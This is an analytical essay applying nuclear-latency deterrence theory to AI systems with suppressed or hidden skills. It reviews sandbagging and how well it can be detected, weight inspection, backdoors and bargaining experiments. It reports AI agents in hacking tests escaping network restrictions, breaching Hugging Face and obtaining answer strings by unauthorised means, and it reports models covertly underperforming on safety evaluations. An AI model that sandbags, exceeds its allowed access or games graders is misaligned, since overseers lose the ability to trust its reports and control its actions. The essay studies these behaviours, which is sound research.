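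Deterrence by proliferation is closer to Volpe's subject. The latent state offers not to build a bomb as long as its rival behaves, and the offer is worthless if the rival expects a bomb anyway. Here Volpe and Fuhrmann disagree about how hard it is for an advanced state to make its restraint believable. Volpe thinks it becomes too hard once a state can both produce bomb material and turn it into a weapon. Fuhrmann thinks the state can still do it by joining treaties and refraining from obvious weapons work.

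Fuhrmann's finding that large plants bring more influence than laboratory work doesn't settle this. Volpe also expects a state to gain by moving from a laboratory to a large plant, because that move puts it in the middle range. A decisive test would compare states with large plants to states that had gone on to prepare the weapon itself.

Japan fits both accounts, because it can make plenty of bomb material but few people think it is building a bomb. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, still ranks Japan, Germany and the Netherlands among the best-placed states. Iran also fits both accounts, because it was close to a bomb but its rivals did not trust it to stop there. In April 2025, Fuhrmann warned that American and Israeli suspicions about Iran's intentions were encouraging calls for preventive attack. Both countries bombed its nuclear sites that June.

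### Europe and "AI latency"

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, propose that Europe copy the nuclear strategy by developing "AI latency", the capacity to put together a "good enough" replacement for foreign AI quickly in a crisis. They think Europe cannot afford to compete with the leading American and Chinese developers, and cite an estimate that full independence in digital technology would cost $300 billion and take a decade. But if Europe only uses foreign AI, it will have nothing to fall back on when a supplier cuts off access.

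The plan centres on a permanent laboratory that would work with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Its staff would fine-tune, adapt and distil these models. Distilling means training a model to imitate a more capable one. Singapore's SEA-LION programme already adapts open-weight models. European governments would also invest in shared data, computing power and skilled people, practise switching between AI suppliers, and agree in advance on what counts as a crisis. Ward-Jackson and McBride name Japan as the clearest example of latency.

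The comparison with Japan is weaker than it looks, because nuclear latency mostly deters by threatening to harm a rival later, while a European replacement for foreign AI would deter by making a cut-off less damaging. A supplier would then gain less from threatening one. If losing access to foreign AI would cost Europe €100 billion a year, and a replacement would recover €70 billion of that, the most Europe would concede to keep its access would fall from €100 billion to €30 billion a year.

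This gives Europe an advantage over a latent nuclear state. Europe does not have to promise to leave its capability unused, so Volpe's upper limit does not apply, and the closer it is to ready, the better. But Europe probably could not extract much by offering not to build the replacement. Japan's leverage over the United States depends on American opposition to a Japanese bomb, and Fuhrmann points out that it would disappear if Washington welcomed one. A supplier might dislike losing European customers, but it has much less to fear from a European language model than from a new nuclear arsenal.

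The nuclear record supports a permanent laboratory. The contrast between Argentina and Belgium suggests that a supplier would take Europe's capacity more seriously if European engineers were adapting models all the time. Fuhrmann's point about fast invasions also applies, because a hospital whose AI service stops today cannot wait months for a new model. Practice at switching suppliers may therefore be worth more than the ability to train a model from scratch. If governments take weeks to agree that there is a crisis, those weeks add to the realization cost.

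The latent capability in this plan is the capacity of people and institutions, which outsiders could judge fairly well from Europe's staff, computers and working models. A suppressed skill in one model's weights is much less like the nuclear case.

### How weights differ from nuclear plants

A rival cannot see a suppressed skill from outside the model, whereas it may be able to photograph an enrichment plant from space. A plant also signals a state's intentions, because acquiring one can be risky. When South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s, the American ambassador warned that South Korea's whole security relationship with the United States was in danger. Fuhrmann argues that a state would not take such risks unless it was serious about keeping its nuclear options open. A's hacking skill, by contrast, may be a by-product of general training in programming,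 so it is weak evidence of what A's developer would do in a dispute.

B can still see some of what A would need, such as A's general ability and its developer's data centres. But these are more like a large nuclear power industry than an enrichment plant, because they are evidence that A, or any rival with similar resources, could have the skill.

Restoring a suppressed skill can also be much faster than building a bomb. If A's side has the data and access, fine-tuning can reverse ordinary suppression in minutes. Fine-tuning corresponds only to the last stage of a bomb programme, since the developer has already spent months and a great deal of computing power on pretraining. B may therefore get no warning that a rival is restoring a skill, even if it had plenty of warning that the rival was training a large model.

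Model weights are easier to protect from destruction than nuclear plants. Fuhrmann argues that a nuclear programme becomes harder to destroy as its plants spread out and its scientists learn to rebuild them. Some equipment is also easy to hide. On the eve of the Gulf War, an Iraqi scientist buried centrifuge components under a rose bush. A's developer could hide complete copies of its weights in several countries, but it would still need computers to run them, and large data centres are hard to hide or move. Bombing a data centre also would not spread radioactive material, a risk that makes attackers hesitate to bomb working nuclear plants.

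Copying also creates a danger that has no close nuclear equivalent. If B steals a copy of A's weights, A's side may not notice, because it still has the original. B could then restore the hacking skill in the copy and use it to find and repair weak points in its own machines.

A latent hacking skill also loses value as rivals improve. A first-generation atomic bomb can still destroy a city, but an attack that works on today's software may fail against next year's. Newer models also tend to be better at hacking than older ones, so a skill that is impressive when a developer suppresses it may be ordinary by the time anyone restores it.

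This loss of value can reduce B's reason to attack early. In the running example, restoring the skill raises A's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.8, which is more than the 0.2 that the two sides together would lose by fighting. If B's defences improved until A had only a 0.55 chance even with the skill restored, the increase would be 0.15, and B would do better to wait. But A's side might then want to use the skill before it lost more value.

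### Which nuclear findings survive

Fuhrmann's claim that a shorter path to a weapon deters better also applies to AI systems, provided that B knows about A's skill and A can restore it before losing. The first condition is harder to meet. A skill that B doesn't suspect cannot deter B, however quickly A could restore it. Deterrence by doubt would be easier, since B can rarely rule out that a rival has hidden abilities. But if B has the same doubt about every capable rival, A gains no advantage over the others.

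Volpe's trade-off also holds here, although the middle range may be hard to reach. Ordinary suppression puts A near the far end, where a promise of restraint is hard to believe, because its developer could take B's payment and then restore the skill cheaply and in secret. Deeper suppression, or leaving the material out of training, could make the promise more believable because breaking it would take longer and cost more. A developer might therefore get more for its restraint if restoring the skill took weeks rather than minutes, as long as B still believed it could be done.

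Restraint probably makes latency safer for AI systems too, but Fuhrmann's percentages describe rival states' votes and can't be applied to them. Restraint is also harder for AI systems to show, because inspectors can visit a declared enrichment plant but can't easily rule out a hidden copy of A's weights. Openness seems to have helped latent states. Whitlark and Mehta report that the United States was more likely to offer cooperation to those whose programmes were in the open, and Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022) argue in *Atomic Ambiguity* that latency leaves others unsure of a state's intentions.

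Mehta and Whitlark's warning about the burdens of latency may apply more strongly to suppressed skills than to nuclear plants. A rival that merely suspects a hidden skill can demand access or restrict A's supply of computing power, so A could face these burdens even if unlearning had already removed the skill.

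## What observed performance reveals about strength

If B suspects that A has a hidden skill, it will usually start by looking at A's observed performance, which includes its test scores, its work for customers and its conduct in earlier disputes. This evidence covers the whole system B would face in a fight, including A's tools, operators and computing power. But A's successes and failures are not equally informative.

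### Why a failure is weaker evidence than a success

If A breaks into a realistic copy of B's machine, A can break into such machines, at least with the setup its side used that day. If A fails, it may lack the skill, or the tester may have used a poor prompt or the wrong tools. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that adding a very short program can greatly raise a model's score. A may also be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability during an assessment.

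Sometimes a model performs poorly because of something its owner has done. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes the system card that Anthropic published for Claude Fable in June 2026. According to the card, if a classifier detected someone using Fable to develop frontier language models, which the terms of service forbid, Fable's performance would silently get worse. Someone testing Fable on such work would have seen a poor result and no explanation.

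Suppose B starts out 80% sure that A is strong, and a tester tries to elicit A's hacking skill. A weak A always fails. A strong A has a 20% chance of being a sandbagger, which fails every time on purpose. If it isn't a sandbagger, it fails a quarter of the time for ordinary reasons, such as a bad prompt. One failure lowers B's estimate from 80% to 62%, and a second lowers it to 50%. More failures can't lower it below 44%, because a sandbagger would fail every test. If A's hacking skill is suppressed and the tester doesn't try to get past the suppression, even a strong A that isn't sandbagging may fail every time, in which case B learns nothing.

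A failed test can also make a fight more likely. When B thinks there is an 80% chance that A is strong, it makes the safe offer of 0.7. If A then fails one test, B's estimate falls below the two-thirds threshold and B offers only 0.3, even though it still thinks A is more likely than not to be strong and fight.

### How a success can mislead

B can also overestimate A if A succeeded in a way B doesn't know about. For example, A may have seen the test's answers during training or found them during the test. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) discusses a case from July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's internal hacking tests escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to exploit particular security flaws and submit a secret string as proof. Many already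 had the strings by unauthorized means, and OpenAI's grader did not check whether they had used the intended flaw. A correct string was therefore poor evidence that an agent could exploit that flaw. Breaking into another company's systems was good evidence of hacking ability, though, and probably more relevant to a rival than the test itself.

A's results are harder to interpret when it had hidden human help. If an expert guided A through an attack, B should discount the result only if the expert would be unavailable or too slow in a real fight.

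A's side may also have used far more computing power on one impressive run than it could use regularly. Or it may have tried many times and shown B only the best attempt. If A succeeds at an attack 5% of the time, 20 private attempts give its side a 64% chance of at least one success to show. B therefore needs to know how many attempts A made and how much computing power they used.

Misleading successes matter most when B did not expect A to be strong. Suppose a weak A has a 10% chance of passing the test because the answers leaked, while a strong A passes 60% of the time, as in the example above. If B was already 80% sure that A was strong, a pass raises its estimate to 96%, but if B started at 10%, a pass raises it to only 40%.

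### How well evaluators detect sandbagging

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest between two teams at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. One team prepared five models. It password-locked two of them to underperform on certain tests. The other three performed at full ability, but the team gave them harmless features that might look suspicious, such as switching languages in the middle of an answer. The other team had to work out which models were sandbagging. It had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 when it could also fine-tune them.

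| Model | Behaviour | Team's confidence that it was sandbagging, before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on a hacking test only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Did its best | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Did its best | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Did its best | 95% | 95% |

The team judged one of the five models correctly in the first stage and two in the second, which is worse than guessing. After the first stage it wrote that Cedar was the only model it would be confident in deploying. Cedar's wrong answers looked like the mistakes of an ordinary, weaker model, so neither reading them nor using special prompts helped. Classifiers based on a model's internal activity did better and correctly flagged sandbagging in one model, but they were also triggered by the harmless quirks, and the team did not trust them enough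 to rely on them. Reading and prompting had mostly worked in an earlier trial with simpler models, so detection seems to depend a lot on how much effort went into the deception.

Fine-tuning was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Fine-tuning on a single correct example from a test restored every sandbagging model's full performance on that test. But it sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues ran out of time before they could fine-tune any model on the hacking test, but they think doing so would probably have caught Oak.

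These results are more encouraging for B than for an evaluator looking for deception, because B cares much more about how strong A could become than about whether A was hiding anything. If one example raises A's hacking score, A's side could presumably use such an example too. The honest models that improved were false alarms in the game, but B would have been right to worry about a rival that could improve in the same way.

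But B would need A's side to let it fine-tune A, and UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that even outside evaluators don't always get that access. It also says the method may be impractical for messy, open-ended tasks where nobody can easily demonstrate a perfect answer. Breaking into a defended network is probably such a task.

The study used one team of detectors and ten models, counting the trial, so it can't provide reliable detection rates. Researchers had also trained its sandbagging models to underperform. A model that decided to sandbag on its own might reveal this in its reasoning, or might adapt to resist elicitation.

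Other researchers have looked for signs of sandbagging in the pattern of a model's answers. One method comes from neuropsychologists, who use it to test whether people are faking an impairment. Someone who doesn't know the answers to multiple-choice questions should score about as well as chance, so someone who scores much worse must know the right answers and be avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser would get ten or fewer right only about once in 7,000 tries. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this test to small models instructed to underperform. The test did not catch them, because they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) treats this position preference as itself a warning sign, but cautions that a sufficiently sophisticated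 model might not show it.

Asking a model whether it is sandbagging is also unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 questions about sandbagging to ordinary models. Llama-3.3-70B wrongly incriminated itself on three of them, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on six. B should therefore give little weight to a confession from A.

Access to a model's internal activity helps only somewhat in detecting sandbagging. UK AISI found that classifiers that had worked well on models instructed to sandbag did worse on models trained to do it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that the performance of these classifiers varies from model to model and that they don't generalize well from one type of deception to another.

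### Sandbagging outside the laboratory

Evidence that models sandbag without special training is newer and more mixed. UK AISI re-examined data from its past tests and found no sandbagging, though some models had recognised that they were in a test or had quietly avoided a task. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, which lists the company's assessments of other developers' models, includes one case in which an early version of a model strategically underperformed.

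OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. The news site Transformer quotes the system card as saying that OpenAI would probably be unable to catch Astra if it tried to sandbag covertly. In November, Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) discussed a report that the model was underperforming covertly on such tasks. Brazilek and Ornament's *Plan B for Alignment* (2026) summarises the finding as models doing worse when a test seems to be about safety and better when it seems to be about capability.

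If that pattern is common, B should consider what a test looks like to A. Failure on an obvious test of dangerous hacking would be weaker evidence that A lacks the skill than failure on routine security work that requires it. A's abilities may also become harder for B to judge, because UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

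### Negotiating skill and the outside option

"Bargaining power" can mean skill at negotiating or the strength of a party's outside option, so if B has seen A make good deals, it may mistake skill for strength. Strength determines the bargaining range, and skill affects where in that range the parties settle. Better negotiating can therefore gain A no more than the width of the range, which is what the two parties would together lose by fighting.

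B can't infer A's strength directly from an earlier settlement. If A once accepted a share of 0.6 when fighting would have reduced each side's payoff by 0.1, its chance of winning could have been anything from 0.5 to 0.7. This range widens as the losses from fighting increase. And if A's earlier opponent did not know how strong A was, A may have persuaded it to concede a larger share than A's strength justified.

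Almost all the experiments on bargaining between language models measure negotiating skill. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100, and no human was involved once trading began. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. After one of the all-Opus runs, participants exchanged the actual goods from its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000 in total.

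In Anthropic's experiment, people whose agent was Opus completed about two more deals each than people whose agent was Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the average price was about $20. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Since the people and their belongings were the same in every run, the gap must come mostly from negotiating skill. Participants did not notice the gap, and they rated the fairness of deals by the two models almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is fair. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or the chance of a sale. The experiment did not vary what the agents knew about each other.

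*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen et al., ICML 2026) tested the effect of capability much more broadly, in more than 5,000 games using over 30 models. Agents divided items, negotiated treaties or decided how to spend a shared budget. The study varied the agents' capability, their number (up to ten) and how far their interests conflicted, but disclosure was not a main variable. More capable agents increased the total gains and took more from weaker ones. Among current leading models, play shifts from fair to exploitative as capability grows. Differences in capability had less effect in the treaty game than in the other two, and letting a model reason for longer did not reliably get it a better deal.

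### When the more capable model does not win

Liang and Xu (2026) found in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that capability was a less reliable guide to which side gets the better deal. In 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the goods was high or low.

More capable models were better at finding valuable deals. The companies' best models, playing against themselves, achieved 98.9% of the greatest possible joint gain, compared with 91.0% for the weakest models. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, while the best models never did. But how the gains were split depended more on which company had made the model than on its capability. When models played against copies of themselves, buyers got an average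 of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's best model was very capable, but it kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to the other companies' best models.

Instructions about patience had an even larger effect. Each agent's prompt specified how much value it would lose with every round of delay, and both agents knew both figures. These figures accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's settings could explain. Outside the experiment, a developer could write any figure in the prompt, regardless of how much it actually loses from delay. If A holds out for a long time, it may therefore have a strong outside option, or its prompt may just make it act patient.

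Good deals are thus only weak evidence of A's hacking skill, and they are evidence mainly because a model that negotiates well is likely to be capable in general. Poor deals are even weaker evidence that A lacks this skill, since a very capable model may still accept low prices when selling. Similar past results also do not mean that two rivals would behave alike in a new dispute. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports a trading game in which people and two older language models made similar gains, 59% and 62% of the theoretical maximum, but GPT-4o, one of the models, bargained very differently from the people.

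### What disclosure changes

B would gain from knowing A's strength in the opening example, but language models do not always use such information well.

In *Who Should Know What?* (November 2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues gave ten models different amounts of information about the other side. In one game, which is close to B's problem, a seller with a private cost and a buyer with a private value bargain over a price. With partial disclosure, each learned only whether any price would benefit both, while with full disclosure each learned the other's exact figure. In most games a model bargained with a copy of itself, so these games show how disclosure affects a model but not how much a stronger model gains from a weaker one.

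In the shortest version, one side made a single offer and the other accepted or refused. GPT-5.1 sellers that made the offer got 68.8% of the gains in successful deals under partial disclosure and 97.3% under full disclosure. With four messages instead of two, full disclosure raised GPT-5.1's rate of agreement from 70% to 93.3%, but the deals became much less equal. These results match the theory, which predicts that when the side making the offer knows the other's limit, fewer deals fail and that side takes nearly all the gains. In longer conversations, several other models, including Claude Opus 5.5, used full information to reach fairly even splits.

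In other games, full disclosure lowered some models' total gains. Erdogan and colleagues ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price, with no chance to revise it. Under partial disclosure, the traders knew how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked. Moving from partial to full disclosure reduced Claude Opus 5.5's total gains from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1%, and Grok 4.7's from 97.4% to 62.1%. Sellers asked for more, buyers offered less, and trades that would have benefited both sides fell through. In a game where players swapped two kinds of resources, full disclosure lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7% to 90.8%, but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten kinds of resources, good trades were harder to find, and nine of the ten models did better with full disclosure.

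So proof of A's strength might not prevent a fight if B responds to precise information by demanding too much. This can't happen in the opening example, where B always makes its best offer by assumption.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found that ignorance could be an advantage. Five models bargained over groceries with copies of themselves. Each side had a price limit, which was the price it could get on the open market, and the researchers varied who knew the other's limit. The better-informed side did worse with all five models, contrary to what theory predicts. When only the seller knew both limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyers took about 70% of the gains. The uninformed side opened with an offer beyond the other's true limit in about two thirds of the games, and the informed side tended to give way.

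B should not conclude that it is better off not knowing how strong A is. In these games, an excessive demand did little harm, because the other side could make a new offer in the next round and some deal was always worth making. At least 97.5% of the games ended in agreement. In B's case, however, a single offer below A's limit starts a fight.

### What the experiments leave untested

A model's own abilities don't determine its outside option in these experiments, so a hidden skill such as hacking would have been of no use to it. Liang and Xu gave both sides nothing if talks failed, so that threats to walk away would not affect the results. In Erdogan and colleagues' resource game, agents without a deal kept what they already had. Miceli-Barone and colleagues did give each side an alternative on the open market, but they set its value themselves.

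The private information in these studies also concerned values, costs and demand, whereas B is uncertain about strength. Fey and Ramsay found that this kind of uncertainty makes conflict harder to rule out.

None of the experiments gives an agent a suppressed ability that it could spend resources to unlock. The closest is a further test in which Miceli-Barone and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit. As a buyer, the model moved prices in its favour by about 45% of the available gains, and it became less honest both as a buyer and as a seller. But the researchers trained it before the bargaining began, using none of the agent's own resources, and the training changed how it negotiated rather than what it could get if talks failed.

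An experiment on latent capability could have two models negotiate how to divide a sum of money. If they couldn't agree, a contest in a harmless skill, such as solving puzzles, would decide who gets it. One model would have that skill locked, but could pay part of its winnings to have it unlocked before the contest. Researchers could vary the fee, the delay and what the other model knows about the lock to see whether settlements follow the locked model's test scores, its full ability, or its full ability minus the cost of unlocking it.

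## Whether weights or performance tell a rival more

When A fails a hacking test, B cannot easily tell whether A lacks the skill or has it but something keeps it from showing. If A has the skill, it is somewhere in A's weights, so B might try to settle the question by inspecting them. How much that would help depends on what B can do with the weights and how well anyone can read them. It also depends on what makes one kind of evidence better than another, which statisticians have defined precisely.

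### Comparing two signals

One way to compare two signals is to fix a decision, such as B's choice of offer, and work out how much each signal would improve it (*Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, 2022). A stricter way is to call one signal more informative than another only if it is at least as useful for every possible decision. Economists name this ranking after the statistician David Blackwell, though in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) he credited it to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman.

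Formally, an experiment is a set of probability distributions over results, one for each possible state of the world. Experiment α is more informative than experiment β if, whatever actions are available, someone who sees the result of α can match any expected losses that β would allow. Showing that adding noise to α reproduces β is enough to prove this. Suppose a hacking test gives the correct verdict on A 90% of the time, and a clerk then reverses 20% of the verdicts at random. The clerk's reports are correct 74% of the time. Anyone with the original verdicts could also reverse 20% of them at random and get equally good reports, so the original verdicts are at least as useful for any decision.

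Blackwell also proved the converse when there are only two possible states, such as a strong A and a weak A. If adding noise to either signal cannot turn it into the other, neither signal is better for every decision.

Many pairs of signals are like this. Suppose a strong A passes a hard test 60% of the time and a weak A never does. Suppose also that a strong A always passes an easy test and a weak A passes it 40% of the time. Passing the hard test proves A is strong, and failing the easy one proves it is weak. The table uses the opening case, in which B offers 0.7 if it thinks A is more than two thirds likely to be strong, and 0.3 otherwise.

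| B's belief that A is strong, before testing | B's expected result with no test | With the hard test | With the easy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

If B thinks that A is probably weak, only the hard test helps. A pass on the easy test would raise B's estimate of the probability that A is strong to just 0.625, which is too low to change its offer. If B already suspects that A is strong, the easy test helps more, because failing it can show that A is weak. Ordinary performance tests resemble the hard test, since a strong A can fail for many reasons. Weight inspection is therefore most useful to B when B already suspects that A is strong, provided that inspection can show that a skill is absent.

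Blackwell's ranking assumes that nobody else reacts when B becomes better informed. Players in a game do react, and *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) points out that a player may therefore prefer a noisier signal. According to *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (2020), more information cannot hurt a player in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. The dispute between A and B is not zero-sum, because a fight would waste part of the prize.

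### What an unlimited inspector could learn

Atkinson (2024) notes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that a network's weights and architecture fully specify its behaviour on every possible input. An inspector with A's weights, the code that runs them and unlimited computing power could therefore repeat any test the model had been given. It could also run tests nobody had tried, including entering every possible twelve-character password. In Blackwell's sense, the weights and code would be at least as informative about the model as any record of its test results.

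Blackwell's ranking ignores the computing needed to extract information from a signal, which can be more than a real inspector has. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) cites research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger in the input sets off. Using cryptography, a developer can build a backdoor that no polynomial-time method (roughly, one that needs a manageable amount of computing) can set off without the trigger. So B could hold a complete copy of A's weights and still have no practical way to bring out a skill that A's developer could unlock immediately with the trigger.

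Even with unlimited computing power, B could not learn everything it wants to know from A's weights, because much of A's strength lies outside them. If A once won a real dispute by breaking into a rival's machines, that record shows that A's side had the computing power, tools and staff to do it in time, which B could not work out from the weights. The record of the whole system is therefore more than a noisy version of the weights, and Blackwell's ranking does not put either one above the other.

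### Reading, running and fine-tuning

"Weight inspection" covers three activities that give B very different evidence.

| Type of inspection | What B does | What B can learn | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | Analyses the numbers without running the model | Signs of hidden behaviour, even if B does not know what sets it off | Reliable results come mostly from small networks |
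| Running a copy | Chooses its own tests, repeats them and watches the model's internal activity | How the model responds to the inputs that B tries | Suppression still works |
| Fine-tuning a copy | Trains the model further and tests it again | How much training it takes to restore a skill | A's side may have different data, methods and resources |

B can learn more by running a copy of A than by watching A from outside, because it can test the copy against a replica of its own machines, restart it from the same point as often as it likes, and vary one detail at a time. It can also examine the copy's internal activity as it runs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one model to translate this activity into text and another to reconstruct the activity from the text. When Anthropic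 used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. B could use such a tool to interpret A's failures. If A fails a hacking test while its internal activity suggests that it has recognised the test, the failure is weaker evidence that A lacks the skill.

But internal activity depends on the input. If A's skill appears only after a password, the activity on every other prompt may look like that of a model without the skill. Kabra and colleagues criticize all methods that study a running model for this reason, and it is their main reason for trying to read weights directly.

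### What reading can find in late 2026

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested how well language models can read and change the weights of other networks. Its 42 tasks cover networks ranging from control programs with about 2,000 weights to language models with seven billion. In the ten reading tasks, the model being tested may analyse the weights but may not run the network. One task is to work out which environment a small network was trained in. Another is to identify the concept a model was taught in fine-tuning by comparing its weights before and after.

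OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.928 out of 1 on these tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744. The smaller Claude models scored about 0.66, and DeepSeek v4-flash scored 0.470. So current models can learn a good deal about a network without running it. Comparing A's weights before and after fine-tuning would be useful to B if it had an older copy of A.

Five other tasks come much closer to B's question. In these, the model must decide whether small changes to a network's weights can produce a requested improvement. Sometimes the network already has the skill but something blocks it, and sometimes the network never learned what it would need, in which case the model should refuse the task. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 scored 0.492, 0.500 and 0.491, which Marasini and colleagues describe as essentially random guessing. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best at reading, scored only 0.260.

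That last figure does not mean that GPT-6.1 Sol was worse than chance at telling blocked skills from missing ones, because runs scored zero if they ended without a valid answer or if the benchmark's automatic audit flagged them for possible cheating. Nobody had reviewed the flagged runs, so all the scores are lower bounds. The evidence is also thin. It covers five tasks at one level of difficulty, with two attempts per task for each Claude model and one for GPT-6.1 Sol. Marasini and colleagues had not finished testing Claude Fable 5.1, a stronger model that might do better. Still, none of the tested models showed that it could make the distinction B cares about most.

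Size alone probably does not explain the difficulty. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,461 problems that involved building, changing or analysing small networks. Astra could write programs to analyse the weights and could run a network up to 50 times. It solved all 448 problems in which the weights alone determined the answer. When the answer depended on how a network would behave on real data that Astra had not seen, such as new photographs, it solved 514 of 742, or 69%. Among the problems that asked for a property of a network, it solved all 40 of the first kind and 65 of 126 of the second.

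The researchers made many of the problems harder until Astra began to fail, so these failure rates are not typical. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra did much better on a sample of the problems that were hardest for the earlier Astra. The contrast still matters for B, because A's hacking skill depends on how A behaves against real software. B may be able to calculate exactly what some part of A's network computes and still not know whether A could get into B's machines.

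An inspector may also see what it expects. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 image classifiers of about 125,000 weights each, as plain text and with no tools. Claude did some impressive arithmetic and correctly inferred that one network had stopped training after about three updates. When the network had been trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Claude found the pattern that separated vehicles from animals.

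Ahmed then changed the order of the classes. Claude still found the split between the two groups, but it misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted, apparently because it relied on its memory of the usual order. It also mistook a highly accurate satellite-image classifier for one trained on CIFAR-10's animal photographs, and suggested "frog" for an output whose main feature responded most strongly to trees. When Ahmed scrambled the weights, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. Most of these results come from single runs, but they suggest that such an inspector would be least reliable when a rival had trained its model in an unfamiliar way.

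Models trained specifically to read weights may do better at narrow questions. Kabra and colleagues trained a language model with three billion weights to answer questions about the weights of tiny networks, such as whether some parts were unusually strong. They then used its answers to search for backdoors in new networks, although none of the networks it was trained on had backdoors. For a standard kind of backdoor, it rated a backdoored network as more suspicious than a clean one 93% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At one setting, it flagged 94% of the backdoored networks and about 20% of the clean ones.

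The figure fell to 81% across a mixture of four kinds of backdoor, including some designed to escape detection. The best simple statistical test was slightly better on the standard kind but did no better than guessing on two of the others. A backdoor works much like a password lock, so the result is encouraging for B. However, the networks had only about 2,000 weights each, and Kabra and colleagues say that feeding in all the weights becomes impractical beyond a few million. Their reader also detects statistical signs that usually accompany a backdoor, not the backdoor. A developer who knew which signs B looked for could try to remove them.

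Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to understand a model's mechanisms in full. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. The teams chose the work they think is most useful, which does not show that a complete explanation is impossible. But B should not expect one soon, and the monitors require a running model.

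### The argument for weights

The argument that weights are the better guide has three premises. Behaviour shows only the minimum that A can do. The rest of A's ability exists only in its weights. And in a conflict that matters to it, A will stop holding back. If all this is true, B will face the full ability in A's weights, however little of it A has shown.

The premise that A's behaviour shows the minimum it can do is right except when a success is misleading. How far A's full ability might exceed that minimum depends on the circumstances. A could be hiding much more ability if it had no reason to take a test seriously than if it lost a fight over something it badly wanted.

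The same premise applies to weight inspection, since failing to find a way to unlock a skill does not prove the skill is absent. Weights would have a clear advantage over performance if B could use them to establish an upper bound on A's ability, but no published method can do that for a large model.

The gap can also lie partly outside the weights. Documents in the prompt can supply facts that the weights lack, as they did for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. Even if A's weights contained no hidden hacking skill, a folder of documents about B's software on its developer's computer could make A dangerous.

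The claim that A will stop holding back is strongest if A was sandbagging, because it can then use its full ability at once. The claim is much weaker if A's developer trained it to refuse or removed the knowledge through unlearning, since A's determination would make little difference until someone retrained it.

### The argument for performance

The opposing argument is that performance is the better guide, because the outcome of a conflict depends on what A can use before it ends. That depends on A's computing power, data, time and access to the weights, as well as on the weights themselves. B cannot tell from the weights whether A has any of these other resources, but A's performance reflects at least some of them.

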